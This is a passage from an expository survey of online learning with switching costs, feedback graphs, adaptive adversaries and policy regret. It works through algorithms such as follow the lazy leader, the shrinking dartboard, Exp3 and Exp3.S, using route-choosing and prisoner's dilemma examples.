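*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) introduces follow the lazy leader, a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader that draws its noise only once. For each arm, the learner places marks N units apart on a number line, with the first mark at a random point between 0 and N. In each round, the learner rounds every arm's total loss up to the next mark and plays the arm with the lowest rounded total.

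The distance from an arm's total to its next mark is uniformly distributed between 0 and N, so in each round the learner chooses each arm with the same probability as if it had added fresh uniform noise. But a rounded total changes only when the true total passes a mark, and a loss of at most 1 moves the total past a mark with probability at most 1/N. With four routes, 10,000 days and N = 200, the office's expected number of switches is at most 200, and Kalai and Vempala's bound limits its regret, excluding switching costs, to 400.

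With full information, a learner can keep both its regret and its number of switches low. Kalai and Vempala explain this with a learner that keeps its noise fixed and always plays the leader, which is the arm with the lowest total loss after the noise is included. While the leader stays the same, the learner's loss equals the growth in the leader's total. The learner can fall behind only when the leader changes, and then by at most one unit, so noise that makes these changes rare reduces both regret and switching costs.

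The shrinking dartboard of Geulen and colleagues does the same for exponential weights. The board starts with equal sectors, one for each arm, and the learner throws a dart and plays the arm it hits. After each round, each arm's sector shrinks by a factor of (1 − η)^loss, where η is the learning rate. If the dart is still inside its sector, the learner keeps the arm. Otherwise, the learner throws again at what remains of the board.

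With two arms and η = 0.1, suppose arm 1 has a loss of 1 in the first round and arm 2 has a loss of 0. The sectors now have sizes 0.9 and 1, so exponential weights would play arm 1 with probability 0.474. The dartboard learner was on arm 1 with probability 0.5 and stays there without a new throw with probability 0.9, so the probability of both is 0.45. The probability that it throws again is 0.05, and a new throw hits arm 1 with probability 0.474, bringing the total for arm 1 to 0.45 + 0.024 = 0.474. The learner changes arms with probability 0.026, whereas one that drew afresh would change with probability 0.5.

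Geulen and colleagues prove that the expected number of new throws is at most 2ηL* + ln K, where L* is the total loss of the best arm. For four routes, 10,000 days and η = 0.01, this is at most about 201. The regret from losses is at most about 239, so the total including switching costs is at most about 440.

Blocking works less well than lazy draws when the learner has full information. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) compares the two methods after reducing a problem of choosing between controllers to learning with full information and switching costs. If the learner draws independently at the start of each block, the best bound is of order T^(2/3) (ln K)^(1/3), while a lazy draw gives √(T ln K). With full information, the T^(2/3) rate is therefore a weakness of the blocking algorithm.

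### A charge on switching is a charge on information

A bandit learner cannot run the dartboard on estimated losses. The calculation above works only if the losses that shrink the sectors don't depend on where the dart is, but a bandit learner can estimate only the loss of the arm it is playing. If an office that rarely switches has just estimated the loss of route A, it will almost certainly still be on A the next day, whatever probability the weights give to A. Dividing the next observed loss by that probability gives an estimate that is wrong on average.

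The T^(2/3) lower bound holds for every bandit learner, so a better estimate would not solve the problem. With full information, the office can compare A and B every day without leaving A, but with bandit feedback it has to switch, and incur the switching cost, to compare them.

Seeing every loss does not help if the losses depend on the previous choice. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, construct an environment in which each route's loss today equals the hidden loss of the route the office used yesterday, plus one unit if using that route would mean switching. An office that sees all four of today's losses still learns only the hidden loss of yesterday's route. The minimax regret is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved the same rate in 2013 for losses that may drift outside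 a fixed range.

### Feedback between the two extremes

Many problems lie between bandit feedback and full information. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (Arora, Marinov and Mohri, 2019) gives the example of a bank that offers shoppers one of several credit cards. The bank also learns something about similar cards from the response to the one it offers, but changing cards requires a new marketing campaign.

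A feedback graph describes what the learner observes in such cases. It has a point for each arm, and an arrow from arm i to arm j means that playing i reveals the loss of j. Under bandit feedback, the only arrows go from each arm to itself, while full information has every possible arrow.

Alon and co-authors showed in 2015 that, without switching costs, regret is of order √T if every arm either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the others. Bandit feedback and full information both satisfy this condition, so it can't explain why switching costs affect only one of them.

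In June 2026, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found the condition that does. With a unit switching cost, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is of order

- √T if every pair of arms has a member that reveals the losses of both;
- γ^(1/3) T^(2/3), or T if that is smaller, for every other graph in which each arm's loss is revealed by some arm;
- T if no arm reveals the loss of some arm.

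Here γ is the domination number, the smallest number of arms that together reveal all the losses. With bandit feedback, γ equals K, which gives the familiar K^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate.

The following table compares the rates with free and costly switching, showing only the dependence on T.

| What the learner observes | Free switching | Unit switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every arm reveals all losses | √T | √T |
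| Every arm reveals only its own loss | √T | T^(2/3) |
| One arm reveals all losses, and at least two others reveal only their own | √T | T^(2/3) |
| One arm reveals all losses, and at least two others reveal nothing | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| No arm reveals the loss of some arm | T | T |

Regret is linear in the last row because the learner cannot tell whether the hidden arm always has loss 0 or always has loss 1. If another arm always has loss 1/2 and the rest have loss 1, any learner has regret of at least T/4 in one of these two cases.

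### Two routes, one of which reveals nothing

The smallest graph that keeps the √T rate has two arms. Suppose the office's transfers on route A pass an exchange that also displays the delay on route B. Using A then reveals both losses, while using B reveals neither. Researchers call this game apple tasting.

If B is better, the office has to spend most of its time there, where it learns nothing. It can find out that B has become worse only by switching to A. If it treated each visit to A as a test of fixed length, it would get the T^(2/3) rate of blocking. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead let what the office observes on A decide how long it stays:

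1. While on B, start a probe each day with probability k by moving to A.
2. During a probe, keep a running total of A's loss minus B's loss since the probe began.
3. Stay on A while this total is negative, and return to B once it reaches zero or more.

Suppose A's losses on the first three days of a probe are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and B's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The running total of A's losses minus B's is −0.2, then −0.3, then 0.3, so the office returns to B on the fourth day. The probe has added 0.3 to the office's losses and two units of switching costs.

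A completed probe adds at most three units of regret. Either the total was negative the day before the probe ended or the probe had just begun, and one day can raise the total by at most 1, so it ends at no more than 1. The two switches add the other two units. The office starts at most kT probes on average, so its average regret compared with always using B is at most 3kT.

The office may also miss a period in which A is better. Call a day decisive if a probe begun on that day would never end, because A would stay ahead until the horizon. A's lead can grow by at most one unit a day, so if A finishes G units ahead of B, there must be at least G decisive days. On each decisive day that the office begins on B, it has a chance k of moving to A for good. On average, it therefore misses at most 1/k such days, and each adds at most one unit to its regret. Completed probes add at most three units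 each, as before, so the regret compared with always using A is at most

1/k + 3kT.

Setting k = 1/√(3T) makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of at most 2√(3T). Over 10,000 days, the office starts a probe about once every 173 days on B, and its regret is at most about 346.

If A is better by 0.01 every day, the first probe never ends, and the office loses only about 1.7 units on average before that probe starts. If B is better by 0.01 every day, each probe lasts one day. The office makes about 58 probes and loses about 116 units, almost all in switching costs. The office doesn't have to estimate the gap before acting in either case. A single switch to A can also provide thousands of comparisons, while a switch in the hard table for bandits provides only a few.

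### An arm that reveals everything is neither necessary nor sufficient

The learner can achieve the √T rate even when no single arm reveals all the losses. In a cycle of three arms, for example, arm 1 reveals its own loss and that of arm 2, arm 2 its own and that of arm 3, and arm 3 its own and that of arm 1. The learner has to switch arms to observe all three losses, but every pair includes an arm that reveals the losses of both, so the regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

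Suppose that arms u and v reveal only their own losses, while a third arm, r, reveals all three. Neither u nor v reveals both losses of their pair, and the rate is T^(2/3). In the hard table, r always has a loss of 1, while the losses of u and v never exceed 3/4. To compare u with v, the learner must either switch between them or play r, which adds at least 1/4 to its loss each time. Both options increase its regret, and the same balance as in the bandit proof gives T^(2/3).

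The original multi-scale walk would not work here, because the learner could play r for one round and see which of u and v has the lower loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore gave each of the two arms its own noise, so that even losses observed in the same round give only a noisy comparison.

An arm like r still helps when there are many arms. Arora and colleagues studied graphs in which one arm reveals all the losses, and designed a learner that switches only to or from that arm. The better the revealing arm looks, the longer the learner stays on it at each visit. The learner's regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, while earlier methods had an extra factor of (K − 1)^(1/3), which is 10 for 1,001 arms.

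With more arms, the √T rate requires only one arrow between each pair, instead of the two that full information has, as long as every arm also reveals its own loss. Removing the arrow between any pair raises the rate to T^(2/3), however much the other arms reveal.

The probing rule does not extend directly to the three-arm cycle. It would have the learner wait on arm 2 to compare arms 1 and 2, on arm 3 to compare arms 2 and 3, and on arm 1 to compare arms 3 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues resolve this conflict with a softer rule they call steering. The learner usually keeps its arm but moves at random so that it plays each arm about as often as exponential weights would. When it observes that another arm has a lower loss than its own, it becomes slightly more likely to move there.

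Steering changes the probability of any sequence of moves between restarts by at most a quarter. The size of this change is known to the learner, which corrects its loss estimates accordingly. These estimates are noisy because the learner moves slowly, and the noise is worst when one arm stays better than another for a long time. Steering also reduces loss the most during these periods, and by the proof, this reduction offsets the regret caused by the noise.

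The constant in the bound is 2^40, or about a trillion. For the three-arm cycle, the bound falls below T only after more than 10^31 rounds, so the theorem determines the rate but does not guarantee good performance over any realistic horizon. The two-arm bound of 2√(3T) avoids this problem because it is below T whenever T is above 12. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the paper's Lean formalisation, which covers all the mathematical results except those on computing time.

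### What extra observations buy

A feedback graph fixes what the learner sees when it plays each arm, but sometimes the learner can choose what to observe. The office, for example, might send a tiny test message over a route it isn't using. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, let a bandit learner make a limited number of such observations with no added loss or switching cost, while still seeing the loss of the arm it plays.

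Up to about K^(1/3) T^(2/3) extra observations do not improve the rate. With a larger number B of extra observations, the minimax regret is of order T√(K/B), up to logarithmic factors. The table below gives the rates for four arms, a million rounds and a unit switching cost, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Extra observations | Regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,900 |
| 1,000 | 15,900 |
| 15,900 | 15,900 |
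| 100,000 | 6,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

The lower-bound proof explains the flat part of the table. In the proof, information can reduce regret by an amount proportional to √M + √B, where M is the number of switches and B is the number of extra observations, so an extra observation helps about as much as a switch. A good bandit learner already makes about 15,900 switches in this example, so another 1,000 comparisons add little.

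Cheng and colleagues also studied a learner that sees no losses automatically but may choose any B losses to observe in total. Its minimax regret is again of order T√(K/B), the same as when switching is free. For four arms and a million rounds, a million freely chosen observations give a regret of about 2,000. An ordinary bandit learner also makes a million observations, one in each round, but its regret is about 15,900. It could achieve regret of that order using only about 15,900 of its observations.

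The algorithm for free observations is a version of the shrinking dartboard. If the learner can make one observation per round, it observes an arm chosen uniformly at random, regardless of which arm it is playing. It multiplies the observed loss by K to make the estimate unbiased, then uses the result to shrink that arm's sector. The choice of observed arm no longer depends on where the dart is, so the dartboard keeps the right probabilities. An office that tests one random route a day can therefore stay on the same route for long periods and still compare all four.

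## When the environment reacts to the learner

One office's transfers hardly affect tomorrow's traffic on the routes it chooses between, but when an airline that sets its fares daily cuts one, competitors may cut theirs too. If the airline lowers a fare for a single day, the extra sales don't show how the lower fare would do once competitors had responded. The airline example comes from de Farias and Megiddo's *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*.

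Ordinary regret is misleading when the environment reacts to the learner, because it evaluates every other arm on a history that playing that arm would never have produced. The same problem arose for the office whose neighbours copy its route.

### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the learner plays this game repeatedly against an opponent who uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

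In any given round, defecting earns more than cooperating, with 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Yet a learner that always cooperates earns 3 a round, while one that always defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, so its average falls towards 1.

Ordinary regret ranks the constant defector above the constant cooperator, even though the cooperator earns more. Over 100 rounds, the defector earns 104. Its opponent cooperates once and defects 99 times, and cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3, so the defector has no regret. The cooperator earns 300 but has a regret of 200, because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. De Farias and Megiddo pointed out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that algorithms that minimise ordinary regret learn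 to defect in this game.

The learner can discover the value of cooperation only by cooperating for several rounds in a row. The following table compares a block of cooperation after a block of defection with a block of defection after a block of cooperation.

| Rounds per block | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
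| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.04 |

The payoff in the first round of each block also depends on the learner's previous move. A block of cooperation starts with a payoff of 0 because the opponent is still copying the learner's last defection, and a block of defection starts with a 5 because the opponent is still copying cooperation. Cooperation earns more than defection only in blocks of four rounds or more. A learner that changes its move every three rounds will therefore rate defection higher, and more data collected this way will not correct the mistake.

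### Policy regret

To define policy regret formally, write f_t(i_1, …, i_t) for the loss in round t, which may now depend on every arm the learner has played so far. The policy regret is the expected value of

Σ f_t(i_1, …, i_t) − min over i of Σ f_t(i, …, i).

In the second sum, the learner plays arm i from the first round on, and the environment reacts to that. In the prisoner's dilemma over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects has a policy regret of 196, and one that always cooperates has none. If the environment is oblivious, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

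Merhav and co-authors studied policy regret with full information in 2002, and Arora and colleagues introduced the term in 2012. The 2012 paper also described how a learner could have low ordinary regret despite high losses. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain arm, the environment gives every arm a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always plays this arm has almost no ordinary regret, because the other arms have the same losses. Its policy regret can still be high, because it might have lost much less by playing another arm from the start.

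### Why no learner can succeed against every adversary

Policy regret is a more meaningful measure, but no learner can keep it sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues proved this with an environment in which the learner's first action determines its losses in all later rounds.

Let y be the arm the learner is most likely to play in the first round, and let p be the probability that it plays y, which is at least 1/K. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so it knows y. It gives every arm a loss of 0 in the first round. From the second round on, it gives every arm a loss of 1 if the learner began with y, and 0 otherwise.

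The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while playing any other arm from the start would have lost nothing. Randomising the first choice lowers p, but never below 1/K, so the policy regret is at least (T − 1)/K, or about 2,500 for four routes and 10,000 days. No later observation can help, because the damage is permanent. Ordinary regret is zero, because all the arms have the same loss in every round.

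A less artificial adversary can defeat Exp3 specifically. In each round, it sets each arm's loss to the probability that Exp3 would play that arm. These probabilities drift towards 1/K, so Exp3's total loss is about T/K. Playing the same arm in every round would give a sublinear total loss, because the adversary's simulated Exp3 would assign that arm less and less probability as its losses accumulated.

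### Blocking when the environment has a limited memory

The impossibility proof needs an adversary whose losses depend on the learner's first move no matter how many rounds have passed. An adversary has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current arm and the m arms before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, and so does a switching cost.

Against such an adversary, the learner can run a bandit algorithm over blocks of B rounds, as it does for switching costs. If R(n) is that algorithm's ordinary regret over n rounds and B is larger than m, Arora and colleagues prove that the policy regret is at most

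B × R(T/B) + mT/B + B.

The first term is the blocked algorithm's regret, as in the case of switching costs. The second accounts for the environment's memory. During the first m rounds of a block, losses may still depend on the arms played in earlier blocks. This can distort the comparison by at most one unit per round in each of about T/B blocks. For the rest of the block, the losses are the same as if the learner had always played the current arm. The last term covers the rounds left over when B does not divide T.

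With Exp3 inside the blocks, balancing the first two terms gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). For four arms, a million rounds and memory m = 3, the recommended block length B is about 30, and the three terms are about 34,000, 100,000 and 30. The learner does not need to know m to choose this B. If it does know m, it can use blocks of 98 rounds, which changes the first two terms to about 62,000 and 31,000 and lowers the total from 134,000 to about 92,000.

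The algorithm that chooses an arm for each block needs a guarantee against adaptive adversaries, because a block's average loss can still depend on the arm played in the previous block. If m is known, the learner can remove this dependence by excluding the first m losses of each block from the average. The method also works if the benchmark can change arms up to S times. Each change affects the comparison in at most one block, so the last term becomes (S + 1)B.

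### What the learner cannot see

Blocking limits the number of switches, but a learner with full information needs more than rare switching against an environment with memory, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2013. Such a learner can achieve √T regret with switching costs, but an environment whose losses depend on the learner's last two choices can force regret of order T^(2/3).

Their proof uses the same idea as Feng and Loh's later construction from the previous section, in which today's losses reveal only the hidden loss of yesterday's arm. But their proof penalizes yesterday's switch instead of today's, so the adversary needs a memory of two choices instead of one. The table shows the resulting rates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

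| Environment | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious with a unit switching cost | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of one or more earlier choices | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

"Full information" in this table means that the learner sees the loss each arm would have given in the current round, given the learner's actual past choices. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2014) describes a richer form, counterfactual feedback, which also reveals what the current losses would have been after any other recent history. With counterfactual feedback, regret returns to the order of √T, so the higher rate comes from not knowing how the environment would have reacted to different past choices.

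Some kinds of memory do not worsen the regret rate, even with bandit feedback. Suppose each day's loss is the average of a hidden value for that day's route and a hidden value for the previous day's. Half of each value then counts on the day the route is taken and half on the next day. Apart from the last day, the total loss is the same as in an ordinary bandit problem, so regret grows as √T. Dekel and colleagues proved this rate for all linear combinations of recent values.

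They also proved that the rate rises to T^(2/3) if the loss is the lower of the last two values, or the higher of them. Taking the lower value can act like a switching cost. Suppose route A has hidden values 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and route B has 1, 0, 1, 0. An office that stays on either route has no loss, because one of its last two values is always 0. But if it switches from A to B just after a 1, it gets another 1, so its loss is 1. Frequent switching can therefore hurt even when there is no explicit switching cost and each route's hidden values are fixed in advance.

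### Decision processes with states

In many environments, the learner's actions change a state, such as the amount of fuel in a tank or the level of a competitor's prices. In an adversarial decision process, each action produces a loss and moves the process to a new state. The adversary sets the loss for every pair of state and action, and can change these losses from round to round. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

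A bandit with switching costs is a simple adversarial decision process. The state is the arm the learner played last, and each action incurs its usual loss, plus one unit if it differs from the state. The benchmark includes the policy "always play arm i" for each arm i, so the lower bound for switching costs also applies to adversarial decision processes. In their 2014 paper on switching costs, Dekel, Koren and colleagues concluded that the minimax regret in these processes is also of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

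A learner can achieve T^(2/3) regret in a decision process only if it can recover from bad states. The environment in which the first move decides everything is a decision process with traps. It has one good state and one bad state, the learner can't leave either, and regret grows linearly with T.

### Following a strategy for longer and longer

Blocks of fixed length suit an environment whose memory is short compared with the block. If the learner has no idea how long the environment takes to respond, it can let the blocks grow. De Farias and Megiddo's first paper does this for a learner choosing among several strategies, each of which may react to the history of play. Their algorithm works in phases:

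1. In phase i, pick a strategy uniformly at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise, pick the strategy with the highest average reward so far.
2. Follow it for n rounds in a row, where n is the number of phases the strategy has had, including this one.
3. Update its average, using only the rewards it earned in phases when the learner followed it.

Hedge and similar algorithms score a strategy even on rounds in which the learner did something else. This algorithm scores a strategy only on rounds in which the learner followed it, so each strategy's average includes the environment's response to it. Against any opponent, the learner's long-run average reward is at least as high as the best average that any strategy achieved while the learner was following it.

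That guarantee alone does not show how well a strategy would have done if the learner had used it from the start. The second paper defines a value that a learner can hope to discover. A strategy has an achievable value μ if there are constants c and τ such that, after any history of play, following the strategy for s rounds gives an expected average reward of at least μ − c/s^τ. The learnable value is the highest such μ. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation has a learnable value of 3, because the first round earns 0 at worst and the average over s rounds is therefore at least 3 − 3/s. Defection has a learnable value of 1.

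De Farias and Megiddo prove that the learner's long-run average reaches the highest learnable value if it explores infinitely often but in an ever smaller share of phases. The original exploration probability of 1/i meets this condition, but learning can be extremely slow. Suppose the learner begins by defecting against tit-for-tat. Cooperation then earns 0 in its first trial, 0 and 3 in its second, and 0, 3 and 3 in its third. Its average doesn't clearly exceed the average from long defection until after the third trial, when it reaches 1.5. The expected number of trials reaches three only after about 600 phases, which amount to nearly 190,000 rounds because the phases of defection keep growing.

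The same calculation gives about 18 phases, or roughly 130 rounds, for an exploration probability of 1/√i. The second paper compares several such schedules by how many phases are enough to bring the average reward, with high probability, within order ε of the best learnable value.

| Exploration schedule | Phases that suffice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 1/i in phase i | Exponential in 1/ε | Very slow |
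| Probability 1/√i in phase i | About 1/ε^5 | Notices later changes more and more slowly |
| Small constant probability | About 1/ε^5 | Always stays slightly below the best value |
| All exploration at the start | Polynomial in 1/ε | Misses any change after exploration ends |

The figures leave out logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of strategies. Halving the margin in the second or third row multiplies the number of phases by 32, and the number of rounds grows even faster if phases get longer. Phases of a fixed length L avoid that faster growth, but the guarantee falls short of the best value by c/L^τ. For cooperation against tit-for-tat, this shortfall is 0.3 with phases of ten rounds.

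### Very large classes of strategies

De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm needs a finite list of strategies. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the approach to infinitely many. Its learner, Follow or Explore, gives each strategy a starting weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It divides time into blocks that slowly get longer. In each block it either explores, drawing a strategy according to these weights, or uses follow-the-perturbed-leader to pick one that has done well.

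The list can even contain every program for a universal computer, with a program of b bits given weight 2^(−b). The learner then does almost as well in the long run as any computable strategy, if the comparison accounts for the situation the learner's own past actions have created.

This method is slow because a strategy with a tiny weight would produce enormous loss estimates, so the learner doesn't use it until a set time. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) describes a version in which a strategy with weight w enters after about w^(−16) blocks. A ten-bit program, with weight 2^(−10), would enter after about 2^160 blocks, or roughly 10^48.

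Even for a finite list, the proved bound on the gap in average loss shrinks only like T^(−1/10). Ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.25 after a million rounds and falls to 0.1 only after ten billion. Poland and Hutter report that a different argument improves the bound to nearly T^(−1/3), which corresponds to total regret of about T^(2/3), the same rate as blocking.

The learner did better in their simulations than these bounds suggest. They used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and gave the learner 16 strategies, one for each way of responding to the last round. Within 20,000 rounds, it learned to cooperate even with an opponent that cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row. A Bayesian planner that looked eight moves ahead learned much faster against ordinary tit-for-tat, but never discovered the benefit of cooperating three times in a row against the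 stricter opponent. When two copies of Follow or Explore played each other, they usually ended up defecting. This is consistent with the theorems, because each copy faces a changing opponent.

### Opponents with predictable reactions

Since 2024, researchers have studied what other conditions an opponent must meet in more complicated games. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games of many episodes, each with several steps and changing states. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent may respond to the learner's recent policies.

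Limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough to make learning efficient. Even an opponent that ignores the learner completely can make learning time grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode, if it changes its policy between episodes. In a game with 50 states, four actions and ten steps, the lower bound on regret grows linearly for about the first million episodes, ignoring constants.

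The problem remains even if the opponent must use the same reaction rule throughout, because an arbitrary rule can produce completely different responses to two almost identical policies. Trying one policy then gives the learner no information about the other. With two actions, four states and five steps, there are 2^20, or about a million, deterministic policies, and the learner may have to try a large share of them. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a consistency condition, under which the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. They prove policy regret of order √T against a consistent opponent with limited memory and a fixed reaction rule.

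In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) reached the same rate in games where the learner sees only part of the state. The learner picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with its data, then keeps it for an epoch of up to 2 episodes, then 4, then 8, and so on. It ends the epoch early if the data contradict the model. Arora shows that the algorithm needs this test, because relying on a wrong model for a long epoch would add too much regret.

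After the learner changes policy, the opponent may keep reacting to old behaviour for up to m episodes, where m is the length of its memory. Because the epochs grow so quickly, these delays add only a term of order mH log T to the policy regret, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For m = 3 and a million episodes, that is about 40H, which is small compared with the main term, which grows with √T.

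These results are consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bounds because the game and the reaction rule stay the same over time. The learner can combine evidence from distant episodes, much as it can compare January with March when payoffs are independent draws, so it loses little information by holding a policy for a long time.

Policy regret usually compares the learner with a fixed action, but in a repeated game a strategy that reacts may do better. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of policy regret whose benchmark can respond to the history and change slowly over time. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two players using tit-for-tat each get an average payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection. Tit-for-tat has linear ordinary regret in this game but sublinear regret under the new definition.

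Liu and colleagues also found that an opponent who looks back only one round can make low regret impossible. This is because the opponent's own last move can carry information about much earlier events. For example, an opponent might cooperate in the first round and afterwards cooperate only if both players made the same move in the previous round. If the learner defects in round 1 and cooperates ever after, the moves differ in round 1, so the opponent defects in round 2. The moves then differ in every later round, and the opponent keeps defecting. The learner earns 0 a round from then on, whereas cooperating from the start would have earned 3. If the learner defected once more, the moves would match and the opponent would cooperate in the next round.

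They rule out such cases by assuming that the influence of past rounds on each player's choice probabilities fades exponentially. This excludes strict tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. The condition is strictest for a simple gradient method that controls a local version of the new regret. For two players, the condition then allows the opponent's probability of cooperating to change by at most about seven percentage points in response to anything the learner has done. The efficient guarantee therefore covers only opponents who react weakly.

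### Mistakes that the learner cannot undo

All the positive results so far assume that the learner's past actions eventually stop affecting the environment. De Farias and Megiddo use the game of matching pennies to show what can happen without this assumption. The learner wins a unit if its coin differs from the opponent's and loses a unit if they match. The opponent has a secret sequence of heads and tails. If the learner's first s moves reproduce it exactly, the opponent shows tails forever, and the learner can win every later round. Otherwise, the opponent tosses a fair coin forever.

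One strategy on the learner's list may contain the secret sequence, but the learner cannot know which. With s = 20, random moves have about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and the learner gets only one attempt. The definition of learnable value therefore requires good results after any history. After a wrong move, even the strategy with the secret sequence averages zero, so its learnable value is zero.

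Poland and Hutter describe an environment in which exploring causes permanent losses. The learner has two actions and loses nothing as long as it repeats its first one. Once it tries the other, both actions have a loss of 1 in every round. Their benchmark compares the learner with what a strategy could achieve from the learner's present situation. After the switch, every strategy loses 1 per round, so the learner meets the guarantee even though its losses never stop. Such a guarantee shows that the learner makes good use of its situation, but not that it avoided getting into a bad one.

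A learner can do better if it has a harmless way to test arms. Suppose each arm in each round has a reward between 0 and 1 and some probability of causing a catastrophe. The net payoff is the reward minus the ratio of this probability to a risk tolerance, which may be as small as 10^(−20). After drawing an arm, the learner either checks it or uses it. Checking reveals the arm's reward and risk without earning anything or causing damage. If the learner uses the arm, it receives the net payoff but learns nothing.

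Exp3 alone would be useless here because its regret bound is proportional to the range of payoffs, which is about 10^20. The learner therefore caps the penalty for risk at a number z and runs Exp3 on the capped payoffs. The cap is safe because the learner always checks an arm whose penalty exceeds z, and so never uses it. It checks less risky arms with lower probability, but never below a minimum rate.

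This approach also assumes that at least one arm never carries any risk, and that the learner has estimates of how often it needs to check each arm. The estimates must never be too low, and their total must be at most a constant multiple of the ideal total. With high probability, both the regret and the number of checks are then of order T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. For a million rounds, the cap is 10, the minimum checking rate is 10 per cent, and the regret and the number of checks are each about 100,000, ignoring constants.

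The number of checks stays low because the safe arm's total payoff is never negative. Exp3 has to do nearly as well as that arm, so it cannot keep drawing arms with large penalties. The capped penalties total at most about T plus the regret, and each check made certain by the risk accounts for z units of penalty. Apart from routine checks, the learner therefore makes only about T/z checks times the factor for overestimated risk.

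These assumptions are hard to meet. It would take a great deal of data or a reliable simulation to avoid ever underestimating the risk of very rare catastrophes. Some learners also have no safe arm. A machine that can switch itself off without harm has one, but a car in moving traffic may not, because stopping can cause an accident.

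## The opposite error of switching too seldom

An office that settles on one route for good does badly if another route becomes better halfway through. Suppose route A has a loss of 0.5 every day for 10,000 days, while route B has a loss of 1 every day for the first 5,000 days and 0 after that. Each route has a total loss of 5,000, so an office that always takes A has no regret. But taking A for the first half and B for the second would have given a total loss of only 2,500.

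Exp3 does little better than an office that always takes A. If the estimates equal their expected values, A's estimated total reward is 2,500 higher than B's after 5,000 days. B then gains half a unit a day on A, so it catches up only on the last day.

### How old results slow a learner down

In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) studied this effect in three common types of algorithm. They measured regret against the best arm in each round and proved that a single change can make this regret grow in proportion to T.

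The example of the two routes comes from their proof for ε-greedy, which plays a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the best average so far. With ε = 0.1, the office tries B about 250 times in the first half and has a loss of 1 each time. B's average matches A's only after another 250 tries with a loss of 0, which take about 5,000 days. A larger ε doesn't help, because the office also collects more bad results for B before the change. With a very small ε, the office may take too long to try an improved route even once. For every ε, some table with one change gives ε-greedy a regret of at least T/8.

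Explore-then-commit tries each arm a fixed number of times and then keeps the one that did best. If the best arm changes just after the trial period, the regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T, or 7,500 for four routes and 10,000 days.

The third type is the confidence rule, which adds a margin to each arm's average reward. In the table for this rule, every arm has a loss of 1 until the margins become small. Then one arm's loss falls to 0 and the others' losses fall by less. If the rule plays one of the others next, that arm's average improves and the rule plays it in every later round. In an example with two arms, the losses fall to 0.62 and 0 in round 191, and the rule keeps playing the arm with a loss of 0.62. For two arms and a million rounds, the proved bound on expected regret is about 466,000.

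Exp3 would have an expected regret of at most about 3,100 on that last table, because one arm is at least as good as the other throughout. It has no such guarantee in the example of the two routes, where the best choice changes.

### Switching regret and Exp3.S

Switching regret compares the learner with the best sequence of arms j_1, …, j_T that changes at most S times:

Σ ℓ_t(i_t) − min over such sequences of Σ ℓ_t(j_t).

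With S = 0, switching regret is ordinary regret. In the example, an office that always takes A has a switching regret of 2,500 for S = 1.

Auer and colleagues designed Exp3.S for this benchmark. It works like Exp3, except that after each round it gives every arm a small share of the total weight. The share is eα/K, where e is about 2.718 and α is usually 1/T. With two routes and 10,000 days, each route receives about 0.014 per cent of the total weight each day.

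Exp3's minimum probability means it keeps trying every arm, but a few good results can't make up for thousands of days of lower rewards. Exp3.S shares weight among the arms, which limits how far any arm can fall behind. When it is tuned for one change, B's share of the weight settles at about 1 per cent in the first half of the example, however long that half lasts. After the change, B catches up with A in about 300 days instead of 5,000, again if the estimates equal their expected values.

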